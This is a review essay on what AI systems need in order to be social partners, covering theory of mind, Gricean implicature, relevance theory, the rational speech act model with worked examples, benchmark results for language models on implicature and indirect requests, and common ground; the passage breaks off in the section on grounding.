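# What an AI Needs to Be a Social Partner: Communicating Meaning and Inferring Intentions

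## What must a machine be able to do to be a social partner?

Social AI is artificial intelligence built to perceive, interpret and respond to the behaviour and mental states of other agents. A social partner is an agent with which a person can talk or act together, each adjusting to the other. The idea of social intelligence comes from psychology. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Social Intelligence (HC-ASI)*, trace it to Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 defined it as the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations". Researchers in social AI still take social intelligence to involve both understanding and acting, though they disagree about what each includes.

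Suppose a household robot starts vacuuming while its owner is trying to nap, and the owner shouts "Don't do that again!" Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, borrow this example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*. They point out that the robot would be wrong to treat the shout as a ban on vacuuming. The owner wants to sleep and the noise prevents it, so the robot should stop now and resume when the owner is awake or out. The owner says none of this. Even the word "that" is ambiguous, since it could mean vacuuming at all, vacuuming in this room, vacuuming on a Sunday, or making a noise near someone who is asleep.

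Even if the robot has understood the order correctly, when it stops cleaning and rolls away in silence, the owner cannot tell whether it will ever clean the floor again. A robot that had taken the order as a permanent ban would have done the same. The robot has to convey what it took the order to mean, for instance by saying that it will finish once the owner is up. It therefore has two tasks, understanding the person and making itself understood, and it can do the first perfectly and still fail at the second.

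### Beliefs, desires and intentions

To understand the owner, the robot has to work out some of the owner's intentional states. Philosophers use this term for any mental state that is about something, so it covers much more than intentions. To believe something is to take it to be true, and a belief can be false, as when the owner wrongly believes that the robot runs on a timer. A desire is for something to be the case, such as the owner's desire to sleep. An intention is a commitment to do something, such as staying on the sofa until four. The owner can want something without intending to act on it yet, and may want a clean floor the whole time but intend to do nothing about it before four.

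Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and use those states to predict or explain their behaviour. Williams, Fiore and Jentsch (2022), in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, treat it as the foundation of social intelligence. Gweon and colleagues prefer a slightly wider concept, commonsense psychology, which also includes the costs and rewards that a person expects from an action. For example, someone who wants tea may not get up for it if the kettle is two floors down, and an observer who ignores the distance will wrongly conclude that the person doesn't want tea.

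*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways for robots, avatars and wearable devices to represent mental states. A purely physical model of the world predicts the next state from the current state and a physical action, p(S′ | S, A), where S contains only the environment E (where things are, how big they are and what they are made of). When a person is present, Liu and colleagues expand the state to S = (E, M, O). M is memory, which holds the person's goals and beliefs, and O is what the person observes, both externally and by introspection. The person then acts according to p(A | E, M, O). Two people in the same kitchen, with the same E, can act differently because their M differs. A robot's camera records the kitchen and the people's movements, but the robot has to infer M.

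Many designers fill in M with beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme that Liu and colleagues trace to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they think and want. They note that neuroscience has found no entity that corresponds to a belief, and that the scheme works poorly for irrational and unconscious behaviour. Other designers store probability distributions over what a person might think, or patterns of activation inside a neural network, which are hard to interpret. Still, beliefs, desires and intentions are the right terms for a robot that has to decide what "that" meant.

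### Why an emotion label or a habit falls short

The robot could register that its owner is angry, perhaps from loudness and pitch alone. That would be useful, but the owner could be angry about a noisy vacuum cleaner, a broken vase or a bad phone call, and the robot needs to know which to decide what to do next. Pan and colleagues list affective ability separately from mentalizing, their word for understanding others' beliefs, intentions and desires and acting on that understanding. Liu and colleagues count emotions among the mental states that a machine should model. Under either classification, labeling the emotion in a face or voice is a different task from finding the beliefs and desires behind it.

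One computational model shows how the two jobs connect. Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023), in *Introduction to 'Cognitive artificial intelligence'*, summarise work by Houlihan and colleagues on people in high-stakes, game-like interactions. The model first uses people's behaviour to infer their mental states, including a preference for equity and a wish to keep a good reputation. It then uses a learned mapping from these states to 20 emotion labels, including joy, relief, guilt and envy. Its predictions quantitatively matched those people made, and the social preferences mattered for almost every emotion. A system would probably need something similar to predict guilt or envy, since both depend on what a person thinks they did or lack.

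Predicting behavior from habit is a more serious alternative to inferring intentions. A robot might learn that its owner lies down at two every afternoon, and keep quiet from two to four. That is good enough for many purposes, but it fails when the owner naps at five, or lies awake at two hoping the floor will be done before guests arrive. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a person picking up a cup makes the same movement whether they intend to drink from it or hand it to someone else.

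Very young children already do more than copy the behaviour they see. Williams and colleagues describe experiments in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to put a block into a hole. The children then put the block into the hole, though they had never seen the adult do so. A learner that only reproduced or extrapolated the movements it had observed would also have missed the hole.

### What the surveys ask for

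Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, whose main subject is four technical challenges for the field, begin with a model that psychologists have validated on people. It contains five competencies:

- Social perception picks up socially relevant information from the senses, such as tension in someone's body language.
- Social knowledge covers both facts and norms.
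- Social memory stores and recalls such knowledge about oneself and others.
- Social reasoning interprets what one perceives and draws inferences from it with the help of common sense.
- Social creativity is the ability to reason counterfactually about social situations.

Mathur and colleagues add a sixth, social interaction, meaning the ability to engage with others in patterns that both sides regulate.

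The robot needs all six abilities in the nap scene. It perceives the irritation in the owner's shout. It knows the norm of keeping quiet around sleepers and remembers that this owner works nights. From this, it reasons that the noise was the offence. It uses creativity to consider whether the owner would have shouted at a robot that was mopping silently. The interaction follows when the robot replies and the owner either grunts assent or corrects it.

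Mathur and colleagues say that social creativity is sometimes called "theory-of-mind". This placement is odd because theory of mind seems to belong under social reasoning as well. The mopping question shows the connection to creativity, since asking what the owner would do if things were different helps the robot understand the owner's mind. But working out that the owner wants to sleep looks like an ordinary inference from what the robot hears and sees, which falls under social reasoning.

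In *Towards Social AI*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) derive a shorter list by asking what a good player needs in social deduction games, where players hide their roles and try to expose one another's. Player A sees over several rounds that B and C readily trust each other, and concludes that they are allies. D seems evasive, and A begins to suspect that D is an enemy posing as a friend. To make these judgements, A has to understand what Lee and colleagues call multimodal cues, reading words together with faces, gestures and gaze. A also has to follow multi-party dynamics, such as who is addressing or interrupting whom, and understand both individual and shared beliefs. Lee and colleagues include social norms, cultural context, relationships and the rules of the game among shared beliefs, which therefore cover much of what Mathur and colleagues call social knowledge.

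Player A could do all this without saying a word, but Williams and colleagues say an agent must also understand the meaning of the social information people convey, and convey information that people can interpret. In their view, it should use its model of a teammate's mind for both. It should explain itself differently to an expert and a novice, and it should notice what a teammate needs to know and share it before the teammate asks. Williams and colleagues report that studies of human teams show high-performing teams excel at this unprompted sharing. A machine can hardly do it without estimating what the other person doesn't know.

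Gweon and colleagues draw the same two-way requirement from research on how children teach and learn. In one experiment, children demonstrated a toy with 20 buttons, only three of which played music. They pressed all 20 for a learner who knew nothing about the toy, because seeing only the working buttons might suggest that every button worked. They pressed just the three for a learner who already knew that only some of the buttons worked. Children also make inferences about a teacher's choices when they are the learners. When an adult who claimed to know all about a toy demonstrated a single function, children concluded that it had no others and explored it less than they did when the adult was new to the toy or stopped partway through the demonstration.

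These experiments are the best reason in this literature to treat the two tasks as a pair. What a demonstration conveys depends on what the demonstrator and the observer each think the other knows, so the demonstrator needs theory of mind as much as the observer does. Gweon and colleagues are careful about extending findings from children to machines, because human communication is far from perfect and machines don't start with human concepts. They treat the human case as a starting point that may not always be the best model.

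### Where the lists agree and differ

Later lists divide the subject in other ways. Pan and colleagues find four abilities in existing definitions: interaction, mentalizing, affect, and role positioning, which means behaving in a way that suits a role such as companion or adviser. *SocialArena* (2026), a study of how to evaluate language models, lists three: keeping to a role consistently, inferring mental states, and working out an appropriate response and how to carry it out. In *Social Artificial Intelligence*, an undated statement of her research programme, the computer scientist Ana Paiva names perception, reasoning, memory and prosociality.

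| Source | Capacities on the list | Place of mental-state inference | Place of making oneself understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | Perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning, creativity, interaction | Reasoning and creativity | Part of interaction |
| Lee and colleagues | Multimodal cues, multi-party dynamics, beliefs | Beliefs | Outside the survey's scope |
| Williams and colleagues | Perceiving, interpreting and generating social cues; theory of mind | The foundation | An explicit requirement |
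| Gweon and colleagues | Commonsense psychology, for learning and for teaching | The foundation | An explicit requirement |
| Pan and colleagues | Interaction, mentalizing, affect, role positioning | Mentalizing | Part of interaction |
| Liu and colleagues | Modelling beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions | The whole subject | No separate item |
| *SocialArena* | Role-playing, mental-state inference, behavioural reasoning | A separate item | Part of behavioural reasoning |
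| *Social Artificial Intelligence* | Perception, reasoning, memory, prosociality | Part of reasoning | No separate item |

*The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review, calls social intelligence in AI fragmented and inconsistently defined. That is a fair description of the headings, but the lists share a common core. Every list includes working out what other agents think or want, and nearly every one starts from observable behaviour. Most of the remaining differences come from scope. Lee and colleagues, who review work on group conversations as well as on pairs, list multi-party dynamics as a separate capacity, while Mathur and colleagues treat the number of people present as a feature of the situation. Mathur and colleagues and Paiva both list memory separately, and it deserves its own entry because a robot without it would need the same correction repeatedly.

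Prosociality, which only Paiva lists, is different in kind. The other entries are skills, and a confidence trickster could have all of them. Williams and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychology, in fact include the use of social techniques to manipulate others among the components of social intelligence, and Liu and colleagues mention deception among the behaviours that a model of minds supports. So a machine could meet every requirement on most of these lists and still be a bad partner. *Building machines that learn and think with people* (2024), which describes AI systems as possible "partners in thought", adds reliability and trustworthiness to its criteria, and these are not social skills in the ordinary sense either. (Whether a partner must also have intentions of its own is a separate dispute.)

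None of the lists counts making a good impression as a capacity, and people form such impressions readily. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 89% of participants had met an AI agent that they perceived as socially intelligent. Two participants rejected the idea of a socially intelligent AI because they thought social intelligence requires genuine feeling or understanding. The study recommends distinguishing what an agent reliably demonstrates from what its users attribute to it. Paiva goes further and argues that current systems lack the basic social capabilities and give only an illusion of being social. Only tests of how these systems perform can settle that claim.

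### Does understanding come first?

Lee and colleagues leave socially behaving agents out of their survey because, they argue, such agents first need social understanding. For example, a robot that misreads what a person means by "that" will give a wrong reply, even if the reply is polite and fluent. Similarly, the children with the 20 buttons could choose the right demonstration only because they had considered what the learner knew.

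It is less clear that understanding must come before acting once the parties can respond to each other. Some researchers, called interactionists, hold that the study of social cognition has to include social interaction. Teachers at Carnegie Mellon University's MultiComp Lab ask their students how much of social intelligence the usual theory-of-mind tests can measure offline, and how much exists only in live exchange. Nick Chater's proposal for a social robot, which Bundy and colleagues summarise, also tends towards the interactionist view. He suggests that partners coordinate by asking "what should *we* think or do?", and that each tries to simulate what the two would agree on if they could discuss it beforehand. In the nap scene, an observer has to decide what "that" meant from the evidence available, but the robot can ask, or can start on the kitchen with the door shut and see whether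 the owner objects. A partner needs some understanding to act sensibly, as Lee and colleagues say, but it also gains understanding by acting.

The person also needs a workable picture of the machine, which the machine's understanding of the person does not guarantee. Gweon and colleagues note that the human mind has no ready-made way to reason about AI, which seems to fall somewhere between an object and an agent. But people can acquire such a picture. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Talone in which some participants were given full information during training about how well a robot teammate performed in different conditions, including near materials that impaired it. Those participants were more likely to trust the robot and to rely on it appropriately.

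## How can an utterance mean more than its words say?

When the owner shouted "Don't do that again!", he or she meant roughly "Don't make a noise while I'm asleep", but most of that meaning was not in the words. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context shapes meaning, offers several explanations of how a hearer works out the rest. These explanations were meant to describe people, but one is precise enough for a machine to compute with, and researchers now draw on all of them to test language models.

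### Speaker meaning and implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker means something by an utterance only if the speaker intends it to have some effect on the hearer, and intends the hearer's recognition of that intention to help bring the effect about. In a 1957 article, he compared showing Mr X a photograph of his wife being too friendly with Mr Y to drawing Mr X a picture of the same thing. The photograph would convince Mr X even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing gives him no reason to believe anything until he realises that the person who drew it is trying to tell him something. Only the drawing is therefore a case of speaker meaning, and talk works the same way. Whether a machine can have such intentions is disputed, but a machine that only has to understand people can use the definition as it stands.

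Grice explained how speakers get across more than they say by assuming that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, give a summary of this cooperative principle, which asks speakers to make the contribution that the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Four maxims spell it out:

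- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer infers from context. Suppose the robot later asks "Can I start on the floor now?" and the owner answers "I'm getting up at four." On Grice's account the robot could reason as follows:

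1. The owner has only said when they will get up, which does not answer a yes-or-no question.
2. The reply therefore seems to break the maxim of Relation, yet nothing suggests that the owner has stopped cooperating.
3. The reply would be relevant if the time of getting up settled when the robot may start.
4. It does settle this if the owner plans to sleep until four and vacuuming would wake them.
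5. The owner can expect the robot to work this out, and has done nothing to stop it.
6. So the owner means that the robot should wait until four.

Most of the difficulty for a machine is in step 4, which requires knowledge about naps and noise that no maxim supplies. The conclusion is also provisional, because the owner could cancel the implicature by adding "but go ahead, I've got earplugs in." Grice took being cancellable as a mark of implicature, since speakers can't cancel what a sentence logically entails without contradicting themselves.

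Other implicatures depend on other maxims. If the owner says "Some of the floor is clean", the robot can infer that not all of it is, because an owner who knew that all of it was clean would have given more information by saying so. Linguists disagree about the source of this inference, called a scalar implicature. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) contrasts Grice's view, on which the hearer first works out the literal meaning of the whole sentence, with the view that grammar itself can add "but not all" to part of a sentence. The sentence "Exactly one student solved some of the problems" supports the grammatical view because it can mean that one student solved some but not all of them while others may have solved every one, a reading that is hard to reach by reasoning about the whole sentence. Both sides accept that hearers draw such inferences in some contexts and not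 in others, so a machine can't always interpret "some" as "some but not all".

### Indirect speech acts

People also use words to do things. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that someone who says "I bet 10 dollars on that" is placing a bet rather than describing one. John Searle later sorted such speech acts into five classes, which *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. Representatives state how things are, directives are attempts to get the hearer to act, commissives commit the speaker to something, expressives express a feeling, and declaratives change a situation by being uttered, as "You are fired!" does.

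In an indirect speech act, the speaker performs one kind of speech act by performing another. "The ice is thin" is a statement, but to children stepping onto a frozen pond it is also a warning. Searle's best-known example is "Can you pass the salt?", which is literally a question about ability. The hearer knows that a diner has little use for that information, and that someone must be able to pass the salt to do so on request, so the question makes sense as a request. The phrase is so common that people hardly need to reason this way to understand it.

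When a request is worded less conventionally, the hearer has to infer more. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale for this from research on politeness across cultures. "Can you open the window?" uses a conventional form. "I wish we had some fresh air" contains only a hint, and "The air feels stuffy" mentions neither the window nor anything the hearer might do.

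### Relevance theory

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed a rival explanation in their 1986 book *Relevance*. They replaced the maxims with a single measure, relevance. An utterance is more relevant the more it changes what the hearer thinks, which they call its cognitive effect, and less relevant the more processing effort it takes to interpret. A speaker implies that the utterance is worth the hearer's effort. The hearer therefore tries interpretations from easiest to hardest and stops at the first one with enough effect to justify the effort.

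For "I'm getting up at four", this explanation is shorter than Grice's because the robot need not notice that the owner seems to have broken a maxim. The easiest context for the robot to bring to mind is the question it has just asked. From that question and the reply, it infers "wait until four". It then knows what to do, so it stops searching.

Relevance theory also covers more than Grice's account. Grice was mainly concerned with what speakers convey beyond what they say, whereas Sperber and Wilson use the same search to explain how a hearer works out what was said, including what "that" refers to in "Don't do that again!" Their theory's weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure effect or effort. Grice's maxims have a similar problem, because two of them can conflict and nothing determines which should take priority, and neither account specifies how confident a robot should be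 in its interpretation.

### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns reasoning like Grice's into a calculation with probabilities. For example, suppose two people are wearing glasses and one of them is also wearing a hat. If a speaker says "my friend has glasses", most hearers would pick the person without the hat, although the description is true of both.

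The model builds up to this inference in three steps, which Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, set out in a form close to this one. It starts with a literal listener, L0, who knows only which descriptions are true of whom:

L0(s | u) ∝ true(u, s) · P(s)

Here u is the utterance and s is a possible state of the world, in this case who the friend is. The term true(u, s) equals 1 if u is true in s and 0 otherwise, and P(s) is the probability the listener gave to s before hearing u. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener divides the results by their total to make them add up to 1. If both people are equally likely at the start, a literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each a probability of 1/2, and one who hears "hat" gives the person with the hat a probability of 1.

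The speaker, S1, chooses words by considering what this listener would make of them:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α · (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

C(u) is the cost of an utterance, such as its length. The rationality parameter α controls how strongly the speaker prefers the most informative option. If all costs are zero, the formula reduces to L0(s | u) raised to the power α. Suppose the speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". If the friend wears only glasses, the speaker must say "glasses", because "hat" would be false. If the friend wears both and α is 1, "glasses" has weight 1/2 and "hat" has weight 1, so the speaker says "glasses" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

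Finally, the pragmatic listener, L1, uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the speaker's choice:

L1(s | u) ∝ S1(u | s) · P(s)

With equal priors, the pragmatic listener assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 to the friend being the person without the hat. When α is 2, the weight of "glasses" for the person with the hat falls to 1/4, so the speaker chooses it with probability 1/5, and the listener's probability rises to 5/6.

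| After or for "my friend has glasses" | Glasses only | Glasses and hat |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speaker's probability of saying it, α = 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief, α = 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Speaker's probability of saying it, α = 2 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief, α = 2 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

As α grows, the pragmatic listener becomes nearly certain that the speaker means the person without the hat. As α approaches 0, the speaker picks at random among true descriptions, but the listener still assigns that person a probability of 2/3, because a speaker with only one true description to choose from is more likely to use it than a speaker with several.

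A machine can use the model to interpret a partner, by computing L1, and to choose its own words, by computing S1. For a friend with a hat, S1 gives "hat" a probability of 2/3 when α is 1 and 4/5 when α is 2. Because S1 includes a model of the listener, the machine chooses words by predicting how its partner will interpret them.

### What the model has to be given

The calculation above depends on the list of things the speaker could have said. If we add a third option, "my friend has glasses and no hat", with no penalty for its length, the implicature disappears. When α is 1, a speaker whose friend wears only glasses then says plain "glasses" with probability 1/3, as does a speaker whose friend also has a hat. The pragmatic listener's probability that the friend wears only glasses therefore returns to 1/2. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Penalizing the longer phrase restores the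 implicature (if the penalty cuts the phrase's weight to a quarter, the listener's probability rises to 2/3), but somebody has to choose the penalty, and in the classic applications a researcher writes out the alternatives by hand.

The researcher also has to supply the context, including who is present and what the listener already believes. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of how people understand alerts in a time-critical task, notes that a message can be clear to a listener with a strong prior belief but leave another listener uncertain. In the glasses example, suppose speaker and listener both start out thinking that the friend is three times as likely to be the person with the hat. When α is 1, the pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" then assigns a probability of only 7/16 to the friend being the other person.

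Language models can do part of this work by generating the alternatives, which removes the need for a handwritten list. Qiu and colleagues use one this way, as do the models in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026). One of those models uses a language model to propose expressions, then picks the one that best identifies a target. However, the calculation then leaves out any alternative the language model doesn't generate.

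The basic model also assumes that speakers know the relevant facts and want only to be informative. Someone who hears "my friend has glasses" might suspect that the speaker never saw the hat. *Must AI Spell It Out?* points out that speaker models that plan around a changing listener had been tested only on simulated listeners, which don't account for the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something. People also speak vaguely on purpose. According to *Social inferencing in communication*, a 2021 workshop abstract, politeness and power affect how direct speakers are, and a good artificial speaker should sometimes leave its partner room for interpretation. Researchers have extended RSA to politeness, but each extension adds a goal whose weight someone must set or estimate.

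### Do language models recognise implicatures?

Language models learn from text and need no list of alternatives. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they draw the same inferences as people, using 271 implicatures that linguists had checked. In a typical item, one person asks "Do you need help with anything?" and another answers "I think C was looking for someone to do X." The model then judges whether it is true that the first person can help by doing X for C. Ninety people rated how likely the same conclusions were. The models included GPT-5.4 and several open-weight families.

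| Kind of implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unstated causal links in newspaper text | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Invented two-line exchanges | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Real recorded conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The perfect score for "some" is less impressive than it looks, because two of the models also scored perfectly when given only the conclusion, without the sentence or its context. They evidently rated "not all" statements as plausible regardless of what had been said. The models' poor score on real conversations is not quite comparable with people's score, because the two were calculated differently. A model got credit if it rated the conclusion more likely true than false, while people got credit if their average rating was above the average for all items, half of which included a remark that cancelled the implicature. Still, every model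 but one did worse than chance on these items, which is hard to explain by scoring alone.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested cancellation. After the answer about C, the speaker adds "Though they must be done by now", which should make the listener less confident in the original inference. To pass, a model had to draw that inference and then weaken it. The best model did this on 40% of the items from real conversations, compared with 72% for people. On these items, GPT-5.4 left its judgment unchanged 96% of the time when the next remark was irrelevant, but updated correctly only 32% of the time, whether the remark cancelled the implicature or strengthened it. A robot with this weakness would keep waiting until four even after its owner mentioned the earplugs.

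Context can also change the meaning of a fixed sentence. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) pairs 300 everyday questions with different scenes. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a game, and an admission when a panicked student says it to classmates. When models had to choose among five interpretations on 400 difficult items, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, while people averaged 88%. The gap is this large partly because Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, and counted an item as difficult partly because models disagreed with people about it.

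The models' errors are more informative than the gap. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model interpreted it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren found that models often inferred more hostility, or more meaning in general, than the scene supported. A partner that mistakes offers of help for insults may be worse than one that misses a hint by being too literal.

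It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. In *DRInQ*, asking models to explain themselves before answering changed their scores little, although a prompt that led them through the question, the context and the speaker's intent helped the smallest models. Reasoning versions of models were among the best in both studies. But *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally.

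### Indirect requests

Koo and colleagues tested 12 models on 240 Korean items in which the same sentence is direct in one setting and indirect in another. "It's nice outside" is a direct answer when someone getting ready to go out asks about the weather, but it is a suggestion to go out when said to someone who has been lying on the sofa all day. Claude 3 Opus did best, with 72% on multiple-choice questions and 65% when answering in its own words. No model matched people, and most did clearly worse on the indirect versions. These models are now several generations old.

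Kim and colleagues tested newer models and put the context in a picture. Each of their 102 items shows a scene and a remark, and the model picks one of four options for what the speaker wants. Gemini 3 got 93% right in English and 88% in Korean, and GPT-5.2 got 82% and 78%. In English, the two models together scored 93% on conventional requests, 100% on strong hints and 70% on mild hints such as "The air feels stuffy." Kim and colleagues report no scores for people, who may also disagree about what a mild hint means, so their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that even the best models struggle with indirectness. When they swapped in pictures from other items, Gemini 3 still got 80% of the English items right, so the remark and the answer options were often enough to find the right answer.

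Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can identify a request when asked what the speaker wants. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) examines what email assistants do when nobody points out the request. The researchers reworded requests without changing the task. Indirect versions conveyed the request through a hint, a stated need, an expression of uncertainty or an observation. Two of the researchers independently checked a sample of 120 rewrites and agreed in every case on whether the task was still the same.

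The main model was gpt-5.6-terra, the newest in any of these studies. Indirect wording lowered its accuracy on questions about an email archive by 3.2 percentage points, from 92.8%. Its success rate fell by 22.4 points, from 52.7%, in conversations where it had to use software tools, and by 10.7 points, from 90.7%, on a set of office email tasks. The assistants mostly failed by leaving out actions they should have taken, and they did not take significantly more wrong actions.

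Implicature does not explain all of this. On the office tasks, formal wording, which states the request directly, lowered scores by 12.2 points, slightly more than indirect wording did. Some of the loss there probably comes from a general sensitivity to phrasing. In the tool-using conversations, indirect wording lowered scores by 22.4 points and formal wording by 13.9, so a failure to infer the request is a better explanation there. In either case, a model that can pick the right meaning from a list may still not act on it.

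### Choosing words for a partner

The party game Wavelength tests both directions of communication. One player sees a target number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. The other player guesses the number. Qiu and colleagues built 100 problems from 50 pairs of opposites and recruited 708 people to write clues and make guesses.

When guessing, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people, and the best model in each family had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. People's guesses were more spread out, while the models tended to concentrate theirs on a few numbers. Adding the RSA calculation did not make the models' guesses significantly more accurate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this concentration leaves the calculation little to adjust, and that the models may already be doing similar reasoning.

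RSA helped the models a good deal when they gave clues. With it, a model produced 32 candidate clues and weighted each by how likely a simulated listener was to guess the target from it. On a scale from short to long with a target of 60, Qwen3 32B offered "Jeans" without RSA, and people guessed 84 on average. With RSA it offered "Novella", and they guessed 49. A human player's clue, "Hollywood movie", led them to guess 59.

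Across all the problems, human guessers missed by an average of 15.5 points when Qwen gave plain clues, 14.2 when it reasoned step by step first, 11.9 when it used RSA, and 11.6 when it used both. With human clues they missed by 9.0, though these clues had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several for each problem. When Qwen was the guesser, its own best clues led to an average miss of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for the human clues. A machine that tests its messages only on a copy of itself can therefore overestimate how well people will understand them.

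*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a speaker model using rewards based on a second model's estimates of where a human listener would look as each word arrives. This produced much better descriptions than rewarding the speaker only when the listener picked the right object. The reason is probably that a reward given only at the end of a description doesn't show which words helped.

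Choosing words well also means knowing what the alternatives would have conveyed. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 22 models could explain why a speaker would prefer one reply to another. Asked "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague might say "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke between people who know each other. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text averaged about 6 out of 10. Models generally scored 8 or more after training on instructions and human preferences.

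This suggests that models learn much of the skill from ordinary text, and that later training adds to it. The scores need some caution, because GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, which people then checked, and GPT-4.1 graded the models' explanations. GPT-4.1's grades correlated well with human grades on a sample. But later training also teaches models to write the kind of explanation that such a grader rates highly, so some of the improvement may be in style.

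### Does it help to tell a model about pragmatics?

Sato and colleagues put a short summary of Grice's theory or of relevance theory into the prompt and told models to reason accordingly. They tested the models on 520 multiple-choice problems involving irony, metaphor, polite deceit, indirect speech and broken conversational maxims. In one, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." Compared with the better of two ordinary prompts, the summary of Grice raised every model's accuracy by at least 3.2 percentage points, and that of Microsoft's phi-4 by 9.6. With it, GPT-4o scored above the human average. Naming a theory without summarizing it raised the larger models' accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

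Any impressive-sounding instruction might have had the same effect, so Sato and colleagues also tried unrelated theories, such as graph theory, and invented ones. One invented theory, "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", held that meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are. None of these did better than the full summaries of the real theories. But the name of the distance theory alone often did better than the name of a real theory alone, so the benefit seems to come from the content of the summaries. Grice's theory usually helped more than relevance theory, and Sato and colleagues suspect this is because Grice appears more often in the models' training text. The difference is not evidence that Grice was right about people.

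Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots, each implying a wish for information, a wish for guidance ("I don't know how to start this assignment") or a feeling. When asked to sort the messages into these three categories, GPT-4o chose the most common human answer for 26 of them. GPT-3.5 did so for 10, which is the number expected from guessing. People sometimes disagreed with each other too, and on one message the most common answer got only 43% of the votes.

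Hota and Jokinen then had five models answer the messages, with and without a brief description of the kind of intent behind each one. The 84 participants who rated the answers on five-point scales found those written with the description more relevant and better overall. The gains in quality were modest, about 0.4 points for messages that sought guidance and close to zero for those that sought information. In a final experiment, 29 new participants compared pairs of answers side by side and preferred the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. That figure probably overstates the usual benefit, since the ten pairs came from cases where earlier ratings had differed by more than two points. Because the description gave the models the intent that a social partner has to infer, the experiments measure how much users benefit when a model knows their intent, but not how often it would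 have inferred that intent without help.

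## How do two partners establish that they have understood each other?

In the models of the last section, a speaker chooses words, a hearer infers what they mean, and the exchange ends there. Either could be wrong without finding out. Real partners usually get another turn. If the owner says "I'm getting up at four" and the robot answers "I'll start the floor then", the owner can see how the robot took the remark and correct any misunderstanding. Grounding is this exchange of evidence by which partners establish that they have understood each other. What they establish becomes part of their common ground, which is what they both know or assume and take each other to know or assume.

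### An endless series of "I know that you know"

The second half of that definition causes trouble. Suppose the owner tells the robot to clean "the usual room", which was the kitchen until last week, when the owner changed it to the study in a shared calendar. The robot has read the new entry, and the owner knows this from checking the robot's log. So both know that the usual room is now the study. But the robot doesn't know that the owner checked the log. It reasons that the owner thinks it missed the change and must therefore mean the kitchen, so it cleans the wrong room.

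Telling the robot about the log would fix this case, but the same problem can return if the owner doesn't know that the robot has been told. However many levels of "I know that you know" the partners have, the next one could be missing. In theory they need infinitely many before one of them can safely say "the usual room", yet people use such phrases all the time without effort.

Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall analysed this puzzle in 1981. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises their view that people rely on shortcuts based on being present together. If the owner and the robot had both been at the calendar when the entry changed, each would have seen the change and seen the other see it. That one event would justify every step in the series, so neither would have to work through them. What one partner has just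 said to the other can serve the same purpose, as can shared membership of a community whose members all know certain things.

### Evidence that is good enough

Even when partners are present together, a listener can mishear or misinterpret what a speaker says. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argue that partners need only enough evidence of understanding for their current purpose, not certainty. This standard is known as the grounding criterion. A speaker needs more evidence that a listener has understood "Throw out the papers on my desk" than "Nice day."

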